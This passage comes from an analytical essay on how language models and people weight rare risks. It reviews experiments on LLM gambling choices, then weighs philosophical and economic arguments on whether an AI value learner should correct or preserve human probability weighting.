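### Learning from outcomes

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested whether models underweight rare events that they learn about from experience, as people often do. They had 110 people and several hundred copies of two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. They did not reveal the odds, but after each round they showed what both options had paid.

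In two of the tasks, one option always paid nothing and the other had a rare outcome:

| Risky option | Average payoff | People chose it | GPT-4o mini chose it | Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of winning 1, 10% chance of losing 10 | −0.1 | 71% | 82–90% | 74–85% |
| 90% chance of losing 1, 10% chance of winning 10 | +0.1 | 28% | 33–49% | 14–16% |

(The ranges cover two ways of showing a model its past results.) Both people and models usually took the gamble with the rare loss and avoided the one with the rare gain, even though this earned them fewer points on average. By these totals, the models underweight rare events much as people do, often more strongly.

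But the models do it for a different reason. Across all four tasks, the rule "choose whichever option paid more in the last round" matched 78–91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. In the first gamble above, the risky option pays more in 90% of rounds, so anyone who follows the rule will take it about 90% of the time. They will appear to underweight the loss even though they react strongly to it right after it happens.

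A rare event influenced people for longer than it influenced the models. Its influence on people was weakest three rounds after it happened and then grew again, as if they increasingly expected a repeat. The models reacted sharply in the first round after the event, but by the second they behaved almost as if it had never happened.

The difference would matter more for rarer events. A system that relied on the last round would ignore a 1-in-10,000 risk of an accident in nearly every decision, avoid the risk completely just after an accident, and then go back to ignoring it. Someone who checked only its average behaviour might say it has a human-like bias.

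Newer models may largely no longer do this. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also gave models records of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still chose mostly by expected value. Conversational models moved much further from expected value, and their choices became more like people's. The test was easier in one respect, because the models read a complete record and made a single choice, while Horowitz and Plonsky had models make a hundred choices in a row.

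### Cautious bids in the St Petersburg game

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the St Petersburg game. Prizes in their version start at 2 dollars, so each possible toss adds 1 dollar to the expected value.

When the number of tosses was unlimited, the models seemed to bid cautiously, as people do. At a standard level of randomness, 26 of the 28 named a finite price, and the median was 10 dollars. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to 21 dollars. By their classification, 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value in this version, unlike people.

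At least eleven models must therefore have offered more for the shortened game than for the full one. Anyone who wants more money should value the full game at least as highly, because it pays at least as much for every possible sequence of tosses. Neugebauer's participants did not show this reversal, since their median offer stayed the same when he allowed longer games.

The result is also some evidence against neglect. A model that ignored chances below 1 in 32, as Nicholas Bernoulli proposed, would value either game at no more than 5 dollars. Someone who maximises expected value will pay 21 dollars for the shortened game only if they give full weight to every prize, including the rarest, which have a chance of about one in a million. So most of these models can take tiny probabilities into account, at least when a simple sum gives the answer.

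Huang and colleagues suggest that models may bid so little for the full game because they have learned what a reasonable answer looks like. The game is famous, and a model trained on many statements that people would pay only a few dollars can give a similar price without weighing the probabilities. Asking the models to answer as a human decision-maker often lowered their bids, but it mostly didn't make them respond to changes in the game as people do. Comparisons of base models with versions trained to follow instructions gave a similar result.

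### Weighting curves that change with the method

Some researchers fit the weighting curve from prospect theory to language models' choices, hoping to summarise in one number how a model treats every probability. A value below 1 means the model overweights small probabilities, and a value above 1 means it underweights them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted the curve to seven models and got estimates from 0.58 to 3.65. By their criteria, prospect theory failed to describe two of the seven.

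Estimates can differ enormously even for the same choices or the same model:

| Whose choices | Source | Estimate | Implied weight of a 1-in-10,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, main formula | 0.79 | 0.0007 |
| The same people | *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, standard formula | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversational version | *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, main formula | 0.75 | 0.001 |
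| Qwen2.5-7B, conversational version | Wang and colleagues | 3.65 | practically 0 |

According to one study, Qwen2.5-7B treats a 1-in-10,000 chance as ten times more likely than it is, while according to the other it ignores the chance. The studies used different gambles and made different assumptions about losses and noise, and neither tested a chance anywhere near that small.

The two estimates for people come from formulas that fit the data about equally well. The standard formula has one parameter for how strongly people dislike losses and another for how consistently they choose. When every outcome is a loss, the data can't separate these two parameters, which seems to push the other estimates to extremes. An estimate of 0.13 can't be taken literally, since it would mean that people give a 1-in-10,000 chance over four times as much weight as a coin toss.

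Even the more sensible estimate isn't very informative, because three pairs of gambles are too few to determine the shape of a curve. The estimate was 0.81 to 0.84 for the leading reasoning models, close to the 0.79 for people, although the models mostly followed expected value and people didn't.

A fitted curve can also make good choices look biased. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed five models and 120 people a row of ten red and blue boxes, one of which hid a coin, and had them bet part of their score on that box's colour. They found that all five models distorted probabilities more than people did, as if likely events were even more likely and unlikely ones even less likely.

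In this game, though, betting on the more common colour is always best. The models almost always did so, even when the split was only 60 to 40, while people sometimes picked the other colour. A curve fitted to the models' choices may therefore suggest that they treat a 60% chance as nearly certain, when they are only picking the more likely colour. The lowest probability was again 10%.

People and models differed more clearly in how much they bet. People bet cautiously when the split was nearly even and raised their bets as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their score whatever the odds. That is close to the strategy with the highest expected score, but with a six-to-four split it carries a 40% chance of losing almost everything.

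The fitted parameters shifted when Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their gambles with phrases such as "highly unlikely". People in an earlier study took that phrase to mean about 10%, and none of the 14 phrases on the list meant a lower probability. A user might call a 1-in-10,000 accident "highly unlikely", and a model that took this to mean 10% would overestimate the risk a thousandfold.

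### Does training on human ratings make models more human?

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers to six classic questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, however, larger and newer models were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

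Bini and colleagues conjecture that models' preferences became more human partly because developers relied more on human feedback, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that larger models retain more of their training text. The questions came from well-known experiments, and many texts report how people answer them. (*Mind the (DH) Gap!* changed the numbers in its gambles to avoid this problem.) The models date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common.

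A larger comparison suggests that ratings may have a different effect. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their further-trained versions predicted people's choices. Developers had usually trained these versions on example answers and then on preferences. The base models won by nearly 10 to 1 in bargaining and other games with several rounds, but the further-trained versions won by 2.2 to 1 in 1,001 choices between lotteries.

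Shapira and colleagues infer that this training shifts models towards behaviour that people endorse. That would help models predict people's choices in simple lotteries, where people mostly act as they endorse, but make predictions worse in long negotiations, where people bluff and retaliate. If the same holds for rare events, ratings could weaken the neglect instead of passing it on, because someone who ignores a small risk may still agree that a good adviser would mention it. But predicting people's choices is not the same as choosing, and the study didn't examine rare events separately.

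Further training can certainly change a model's attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, asked small open models to choose between randomly generated lotteries. For a base version of Llama 3.1, the best-fitting utility function predicted 70% of the choices, and for the version trained to follow instructions it predicted 94%. They also tried to give models a particular attitude to risk, and found that training worked more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt.

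Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise used fine-tuning to produce a chosen risk attitude. The twelve models they tested were all risk-averse when investing, but to different degrees, and their preferences changed with the experimental prompt. By contrast, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on steering a drone, assessing emergency patients and investing money, and found that some of the models were consistently cautious or bold.

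A developer who can set a model's attitude to risk on purpose can presumably also change it by accident. But none of these studies shows that human ratings have made a model neglect small probabilities.

### Humanline and the probabilities of words

*Online* training methods, in which the model keeps producing new answers for feedback, are slower and more expensive than *offline* methods, which use a fixed collection of answers, but they generally work better. Researchers usually explain this advantage with the theory of reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues propose an explanation based on prospect theory.

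They treat each text a model might produce as an outcome of a gamble. To measure the outcome, they divide the probability the model now gives the text by the probability an earlier copy, the reference model, gives it, and take the logarithm of the ratio. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 20%, the ratio is 2 and the outcome is ln 2, or about 0.69.

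Next, they assume that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce each output, just as they misjudge the odds of a gamble for money. If so, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to typical ones, and training should use outputs in the proportions that people perceive. Outputs that the current model has just produced come closer to those proportions than outputs from elsewhere, which would explain why online methods work better.

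The theory also offers a new interpretation of *clipping*, a feature of two popular training methods, PPO and GRPO. Researchers introduced clipping to keep training stable by limiting how far an update can move the model. For example, if the permitted range for the ratio is 0.8 to 1.2 and a word's ratio has already risen to 1.2, the clipped part of the formula doesn't push it higher.

Liu and colleagues designed a procedure that imitates human perception by rejecting some words. It compares each word's ratio with random thresholds, and words that fail the comparison don't affect the update. The researchers prove that clipping is a special case of this procedure with fixed thresholds.

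Clipping belongs to the same mathematical family as the human distortion but is far from the human cases, so the proof doesn't show that clipping matches human perception. In the version of the procedure that follows the weighting curve, the parameter that controls how the random threshold varies is between 0 and 1. The threshold becomes fixed, as in clipping, only as that parameter grows without limit.

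Liu and colleagues then built "humanline" versions of three training methods, which clip the ratios before they enter the formula and regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. On open-ended instructions, a Llama 3 model trained online beat a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as one trained offline did. The humanline versions closed this gap using the same offline data. In mathematics, a small Qwen model reached about 59% accuracy, the same as with normal online training, when new answers were collected 64 times less often.

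These results are useful for engineering but are weak evidence for the theory. Most of the improvement came from replacing the reference model, and less came from the clipping, which represents the distortion of probability. The method also helped in mathematics, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on how people perceive it. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because models reason in human language. It is at least as plausible that the changes help training for reasons unrelated to perception.

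Even if the theory is correct, it concerns the probabilities of a model's outputs, not of events in the world. A model may have a 1-in-10,000 chance of writing the word "accident" and still calculate correctly with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a real accident. Training that distorts the probability of writing the word need not affect how the model handles the probability of the event. Liu and colleagues compared the quality of answers and didn't test choices under risk.

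They also assume the shape of the distortion, borrowing it from experiments with money because they consider it infeasible to measure how people perceive the probabilities of so many possible outputs. They list this among their limitations. The borrowed curve overweights rare extremes, so it could not represent someone who ignores them.

### Risks that nobody points out

The St Petersburg games are the only experiments here known to include chances far below 1%, and those chances come after a long series of more likely prizes. None of these studies asked a model what it would pay to remove a single 1-in-10,000 risk, or tested whether its answer changes when the accident becomes ten times worse or ten times more likely. Reasoning models would probably do well on such a test, because multiplying by 0.0001 is no harder than multiplying by 0.1.

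Language models might do worse when nobody states the risk. In all the gambling experiments, the prompt either names the possible outcomes or shows past ones. A person who asks for help planning a trip provides neither, so the model has to think of the rare danger and decide whether to mention it. If it leaves the danger out, the user is in the same position as someone who never learned of it. A model could therefore neglect risks even if it calculated perfectly with every probability it read.

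To find out whether any neglect comes from human ratings, researchers could also train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one copy's ratings would come from people who ignore small risks and the other's from people who don't. If the copies then gave different advice about the 10-dollar precaution, the ratings would be the likely cause. Comparing a base model with its finished version isn't enough, because developers usually change several things between the two.

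## Is the weighting a mistake or part of what people value?

Suppose a learner has correctly inferred that someone would hate to have an accident but gives no weight to a 1-in-10,000 chance of one. It still has to decide what to do for them. It could use the actual probability and buy the 10-dollar precaution, or give the risk no weight, as the person does, and skip the precaution.

The argument for using the actual probability goes like this:

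1. Value learning should capture what people want, not the errors they make in pursuing it.
2. Distorted decision weights come from limits of attention, memory or calculation.
3. People would give up these weights if they reflected on them.
4. So a learner should remove the distortion and plan with the actual probabilities.

The argument that the weighting is a mistake is strong when people haven't noticed a risk or have judged it from too few observations. It is weaker when they know the odds, because experiments give conflicting evidence about whether their weighting is an error, and many people stand by choices that break the rules of expected utility.

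### What makes a choice an error

Hardly anyone wants an AI system to copy people's slips and misunderstandings, but it's hard to tell which choices contain them. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice *improvable* if someone with the same information and aims, but a perfect ability to calculate, would choose differently.

A choice can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options or their consequences, or because they understand both but fail to find the option that best suits their aims. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could show that the aims themselves are wrong. If someone knows all the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, listing the risks again doesn't show that they are mistaken. The same goes for someone who knows the odds of an accident, understands what it would be like, and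 keeps the 10 dollars.

An improvable choice needn't be a mistake. It can be sensible for a person to take a shortcut rather than spend an hour on a small decision, even though a machine that calculates almost instantly could choose better for them. Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to label a sound choice improvable than to miss a flawed one, because the label can justify overruling people.

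### Probability weighting without probabilities

If people distort probabilities because gambles are hard to evaluate, they should make similar errors about equally complicated options that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. One set had 25 dollars in each of 10 boxes and nothing in the other 90. The lottery version paid the contents of one box chosen at random. The "mirror" version paid the average of all 100 boxes, which was 2.50 dollars for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at anything other than 2.50 dollars is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

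The 184 online participants in the main experiment made such mistakes in the fourfold pattern, for example by overvaluing mirrors of unlikely gains. The pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and people who showed it strongly in one task tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so Oprea doubts that hard arithmetic caused the mistakes. He thinks people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly, and concludes that policy shouldn't treat probability weighting as something people want.

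Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, argue that the experiment mainly measured confusion. Three-quarters of the participants gave at least one wrong answer to questions about how the boxes worked. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly, but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of 25 dollars above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

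Confusion alone can produce something like the fourfold pattern. A person who picks at random from a list of prices between 0 and 25 dollars will pick 12.50 on average. That is far above the expected value of a 10% chance of 25 dollars, which is 2.50, and far below that of a 90% chance, which is 22.50. Confused people would make this error with both lotteries and mirrors, which could also explain the correlation between the two.

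In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that his critics' result depends on using medians. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors still shows the pattern, and the correlation remains. He also says the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them.

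Both sides describe the data correctly. Most people who got every question right also priced the mirrors correctly, while a minority made large errors, usually in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers distort averages more than medians, and even in this careful group 12.4% were incoherent, so Oprea's average doesn't rule out confusion as the cause.

A choice between two options is a cleaner test, because random answers push the results towards 50:50 rather than the fourfold pattern. Two such experiments gave conflicting results. According to Oprea, Vieider found that people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Wu, one of Oprea's critics, found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.

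Bernheim and colleagues ran a larger test, with 999 people in the main experiment. For each choice, participants also filled in a table of what every possible draw would pay and how likely it was. In the choices without risk, the researchers found little sign of the usual patterns after excluding people who had mistaken those choices for gambles. In the risky choices, people who filled in the table correctly showed a stronger common-ratio effect (15 percentage points) than people who got it wrong (8 points). That is hard to explain if the effect comes from misreading the gamble. But the tables missed many objective errors in the riskless choices, so they may have missed some in the risky ones too.

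Complexity therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the overweighting in experiments. This evidence has little bearing on neglect, because the lowest probability was 10% in Oprea's experiment and 2% in Bernheim and colleagues', and both were meant to explain how people respond to ordinary gambles.

### Being unsure of one's own best choice

Economists have also asked people how sure they are. *Cognitive uncertainty* is a person's doubt about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. For example, Enke and Graeber (2026) write in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* that they themselves can't say exactly what guaranteed sum would be as good to them as a 75% chance of 80 dollars. In their earlier work, including a 2023 paper, people with more cognitive uncertainty responded less to changes in the facts of a decision.

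When people respond only weakly to differences in probability, their choices can look as if they follow a weighting curve. Suppose an unsure person moves every probability a tenth of the way towards 50%. They treat a 90% chance as 86% and a 10% chance as 14%, so they underweight likely events and overweight unlikely ones. But they treat a 1-in-10,000 chance as about 5%, which is 500 times too high. This kind of uncertainty would make people pay far too much for the precaution, so it can't explain why they refuse it.

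Doubt also doesn't reliably identify mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues found that people were less confident when their choices didn't show the usual departures from expected utility. A learner that treated low confidence as a sign of error would therefore classify choices that follow expected utility as mistakes.

The two groups also disagree about what people mean when they report doubt. In the survey by Bernheim and colleagues, the reason people rated highest was that they couldn't be sure what they would receive, so they might have doubted their luck in the draw rather than their decision. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and asked a follow-up question. When people rated this reason highest, they indicated in 74% of answers that the uncertain outcome made it hard to know which option was best. Enke and Graeber conclude that the doubt is real, but agree that it doesn't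 always signal a mistake. They suggest that anomalies may reflect "imperfect information" rather than mistakes or unusual preferences. On that view, a person who refuses the precaution has only a rough idea of what they want, and a learner should treat the refusal as weak evidence of their preferences.

### Why a limited mind might exaggerate rare events

Even if distorted weights come from mental limits, they may be a good way of coping with those limits. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, assume that people judge an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If people imagined outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, they would often miss the one that mattered most. In Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, a player would have to imagine 51 rounds to have a 99.99% chance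 of imagining at least one fatal shot. For a one-in-a-million disaster, people would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have even a 50% chance of considering it.

A mind with time for only a handful of outcomes does better if it imagines extreme ones more often than they happen. Lieder and colleagues borrow a technique from statistics called *importance sampling*. To make the estimate as steady as possible, the mind should imagine each outcome with a frequency proportional to

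probability × distance of the outcome's value from the action's expected value

A motorcycle ride without a helmet might carry a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1 billion, with every other outcome worth roughly zero. The expected value is then about −1,000. The formula gives the disaster a weight of one millionth times a billion, or 1,000. The other outcomes together have a probability of almost 1 and are 1,000 away from the expected value, so their weight is also about 1,000. The rider should therefore imagine the disaster about half the time.

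The rider must then give each imagined disaster much less weight, to make up for having imagined it so often. This correction works well when the rider imagines many outcomes, but with only a few, the estimate is still biased towards extremes. Lieder and colleagues argue that the bias is worth accepting, because the alternative is to ignore the disaster almost every time.

Overweighting can also compensate for errors within the brain. The American Economic Association's *Can it be rational to overweight very unlikely events?* (2016) describes a model by the economists Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart in which one part of the brain estimates a probability and sends it, with some noise, to another part that decides. When most gambles are bad, one that looks good often does so only because of the noise. People do better if the first part exaggerates, for example by reporting a 1% chance as 10%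 and a 99% chance as 90%. Small dangers then seem larger and likely successes less certain, which stops people from taking many bad gambles. The same habit leads to bad choices with modern lotteries, which offer enormous prizes that were rare when the habit evolved.

In both accounts, the distortion is useful only because it compensates for a limitation. A machine that can multiply an accident's probability of 0.0001 by its severity doesn't need to exaggerate that probability to give the accident due weight. Copying the exaggeration would make its decisions worse.

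Machines also have limits. The simulated robot that Tung and colleagues tested evaluated each action from 50 trial runs, so it would usually miss a 1-in-1,000 collision. A system like that could sensibly simulate collisions more often than they occur, as long as it corrected for this afterwards. But how much it exaggerates their frequency should depend on its own limits, not its user's.

These theories explain overweighting better than neglect. They imply that a well-adapted mind would think about a rare catastrophe too often, so a person who never thinks about it is doing badly even by the standards of a limited mind. The exception is a danger the person has never learned of and so can't imagine.

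### What people do when they see the conflict

If the weighting is an error, people should want to correct it once they notice it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first said which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. If they selected a rule, the researchers might later use it to choose for them, with real money at stake. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them to break the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

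The most important rule here is *independence*. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, as long as the other 90% is the same. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* explains that this rule makes preferences proportional to probabilities. Someone whose decision weights differ from the probabilities will break this rule in some choices.

Of the participants, 83% wanted to follow independence, and 75% of those went on to break it. These are the results when they saw the conflict:

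| Response to the conflict | All six rules | Independence only |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 34% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 16% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 47% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 3% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes. But people changed their choices to fit independence in only about a third of conflicts, and some of them may just have been obliging the researchers. People who had selected a deliberately bad rule, the reverse of independence, also changed their choices to fit it in 24% of conflicts.

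Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, analysed the same data rule by rule. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, and independence wasn't one of them. The two are transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice among the rest. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often fail to recognise that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out. If so, people can leave a conflict unresolved without endorsing it.

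Other experiments found more intentional violations. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, let people revise all their choices and dropped the deliberately bad rules, which might have made the sensible ones look more attractive. About a quarter of the patterns were violations that they could clearly classify. Nearly 70% of these were intentional, meaning that people kept the choices and rejected the rule.

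One pair of lotteries in this experiment shows why somebody might do that. Both have a 20% chance of paying 30 euros. The better one also has a 42% chance of paying 9 euros, compared with 38% for the other. But a single draw decides what both lotteries pay, and in one draw out of five the worse lottery pays 30 euros while the better one pays nothing. Someone who would hate that could knowingly choose the worse lottery. Herweg and colleagues picked problems in which regret gives people a reason to break the rules, so the share of deliberate violations may be lower elsewhere. The rules in the experiment also didn't include independence itself.

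Humphrey and Kruse, whose work Herweg and colleagues review, gave people arguments for and against their own choices, and many kept the choices that broke the rules. By contrast, in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) pointed out inconsistencies in people's hypothetical choices. According to Herweg and colleagues, these people on average revised their choices towards what independence requires.

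So some people switch to expected utility after reflection, while others keep their original choices. A learner can't assume that its user would switch.

None of these experiments had people reflect on their neglect of a tiny risk. A researcher could find people who would pay 20,000 dollars to remove a 10% chance of an accident but not 10 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same accident, and point out that these choices conflict. If they weight 10% correctly, the first choice implies that the accident is at least as bad to them as losing 200,000 dollars. Removing the smaller risk is then worth at least 20 dollars to them, twice its price. Some people would probably be surprised and pay, while others would say they don't want to live by such calculations, but we don't know how many would do either.

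### Which attitude would a learner preserve?

A learner designed to respect people's weights would need a way to choose which weights to respect, because they change with how people learn the odds. Hertwig (2011), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, points out that the whole fourfold pattern of risk attitudes reverses when people learn the odds by sampling rather than reading them. If weighting expressed a single attitude to risk, someone who wanted insurance after reading a leaflet should still want it after a few uneventful years.

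Oprea also ran a version in which people named a price instead of choosing from a list of prices. This changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. A preference that depends this heavily on how the question is asked is a poor guide to what somebody wants.

People may have a stable attitude toward tiny probabilities even though their choices reverse between description and experience. The results of Cubitt and colleagues suggest that small samples may only obscure this attitude. The neglect that comes from small samples isn't part of the attitude, and a system learning people's values has no reason to preserve it.

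### Weighting as a reasonable attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the best-developed defence of weighting in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a reasonable person can care about more than the average result of a gamble. They may care especially about how bad or how good things could get, without being confused about the odds.

Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, ranks the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and then adds each possible improvement:

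REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here u is the value of an outcome, and p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better, with the other probabilities up to pₙ defined the same way. The function r describes how much the person cares about a chance of improvement. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to possible improvements and more to the worst case.

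Suppose an accident would be as bad as losing 80,000 dollars, and its probability is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is 8 dollars, so someone who follows expected utility and values every dollar equally refuses to pay 10 dollars for the precaution. For someone with r(p) = p², the value of running the risk is

−80,000 + 0.9999² × 80,000 ≈ −16

This person will pay up to 16 dollars, so they buy the precaution. They know the odds and value the accident as the other person does, but they give the worst outcome about twice as much weight. If Buchak is right, a system that "corrected" their weight to 1 in 10,000 would replace their attitude to risk with its designer's.

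Prospect theory ranks outcomes in a similar way, but it is meant to describe people's choices, while Buchak aims to say which choices are rational. Her theory also has no reference point that separates gains from losses, so it doesn't justify changing your mind when a salesman describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

It also gives little support to neglect. To refuse a 10-dollar precaution when the accident is as bad as losing 5 million dollars, a person must give a 1-in-10,000 chance a weight of less than 2 in a million. The formula allows this, because r can rise steeply and flatten out near 1. But concern about the worst case can't justify such a low weight, because this person gives the worst case less weight than expected utility does. If r is completely flat at the top, they don't prefer to remove the risk even for free. Defending that needs a different argument, such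 as one based on the threshold rules in the next section.

Critics of Buchak reply that anyone who breaks independence can end up working against themselves. In the common-ratio effect, someone prefers a sure 100,000 dollars to a coin toss for 300,000 but reverses that preference when both chances are tiny. If this person has a ticket with a 2-in-a-million chance of reaching the choice between the sure sum and the coin toss, they want to commit to the coin toss before the draw and might pay a little to do so. If the ticket wins, they would pay to get out of the commitment.

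A person who foresees this can avoid the loss, either by sticking to the original plan or by refusing to pay for a commitment they will regret. *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that people can rank their options and choose consistently without independence. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't prove that everyone must use expected utility.

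### Is there a rational agent inside?

The argument for correction depends on people having true preferences that a learner can uncover by removing their errors. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who correct choices for bias implicitly picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become behaviour. A learner that divides a person into a reward function and a biased planner relies on much the same picture.

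Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that psychology gives us no reason to believe in the inner agent. Suppose a cafeteria customer knows how cake and fruit taste and how each affects their health, but takes whichever is at the front. Even with perfect memory and unlimited reasoning ability, they might not choose the same thing every time, because what they feel like eating may depend on what they see first. Similarly, if someone would buy a precaution after seeing photographs of a crash but not after reading a statistic, there may be no fact about how much weight they "really" give the accident.

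This is a serious problem if we claim that a learner has found the true weight behind someone's inconsistent choices. It matters much less when the person has a false belief. Someone who thinks a hazard doesn't exist is wrong about the world, and we can say so without assuming that they have a perfectly consistent inner self. We don't need that assumption to take second thoughts seriously either, because someone who sees two of their choices side by side and changes one has actually made the revised choice. That choice is better evidence of what they want than the original, but it isn't proof, because it might depend on how the researcher presented the conflict.

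Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the idea that an inner agent, if one existed, would follow expected utility. They reject expected utility as the standard of rationality for people and AI systems. In their view, rational agents need not comply with it, and complying isn't enough, because the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They add that people may hold values with no common scale and often construct their preferences from reasons while they decide. Someone weighing 10 dollars against a small chance of being paralysed may have no set trade-off between the two until somebody asks them to choose.

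They conclude that a general-purpose AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than maximise its user's preferences. They offer their arguments as the outline of a research programme, not as decisive proof.

Even if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, and there can be several reasonable ways to respond to a 1-in-10,000 chance, overlooking it can still be a mistake. They accept that people make such mistakes, and they recommend that learners model the limits of human reasoning. By their own standard, learners might even need to pay more attention to small risks than people do. We expect a safety engineer to think about failures that passengers never consider, and many people would expect the same of an assistant that makes safety decisions for them.

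### Attitudes to risk and unnoticed risks

Behaviour that looks like neglect can come from a considered attitude or from never having thought about the danger. Hertwig describes the area around Mount Vesuvius that an eruption destroyed in the Bronze Age. At least three million people live there now, and the regional authorities have found it very hard to persuade them to leave, even with considerable incentives.

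Three residents may turn down the same offer for different reasons. One knows the volcano's history and stays because family and home matter more. Another has seen only quiet years and has never seriously considered an eruption. A third can quote the scientists' warnings but feels sure the volcano won't erupt.

The first resident's choice has the strongest claim to respect, and a system that kept pressing them to move would act against something they value. The second hasn't expressed any attitude to the risk, so copying their apparent indifference would preserve a gap in their knowledge. The third is the hardest case because they have the information but it doesn't affect what they do.

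To decide whether someone like the third resident has a stable attitude, we would need to know whether they treat other risks of the same size the same way, whether they change their mind when the risk is described differently, and whether they stand by the choice after seeing how it conflicts with others they have made. It isn't enough that they knew the odds. The 199 Dutch homeowners who refused to insure against a 1-in-10,000 flood had read the probability, but Robinson and Botzen's results don't show whether they would have defended the refusal.

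It is much easier to find out that someone hasn't noticed a risk than that they have weighted it mistakenly, because a few questions about what they think could happen will often reveal the oversight. Telling them about the risk also leaves the decision with them. Replacing the weight they give a risk when they already know the odds goes further, and needs better evidence that the weight is a mistake by their own standards.

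## Can it be rational to ignore tiny probabilities?

Suppose someone thinks an accident would be as bad as losing 5 million dollars, knows that its chance is 1 in 10,000, and still won't pay 10 dollars to remove the risk. Buchak's theory doesn't justify this refusal, because concern about the worst case would lead them to give the accident more weight. They could instead argue that some probabilities are small enough to ignore. Several philosophers defend a rule of this kind, mainly because expected utility theory has strange implications for tiny chances of enormous prizes.

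Every known way of handling tiny probabilities has a serious drawback, so ignoring them isn't obviously irrational. But the best arguments for ignoring them concern chances far smaller than 1 in 10,000, and the rule philosophers defend is very different from what people do.

### When no chance is too small to matter

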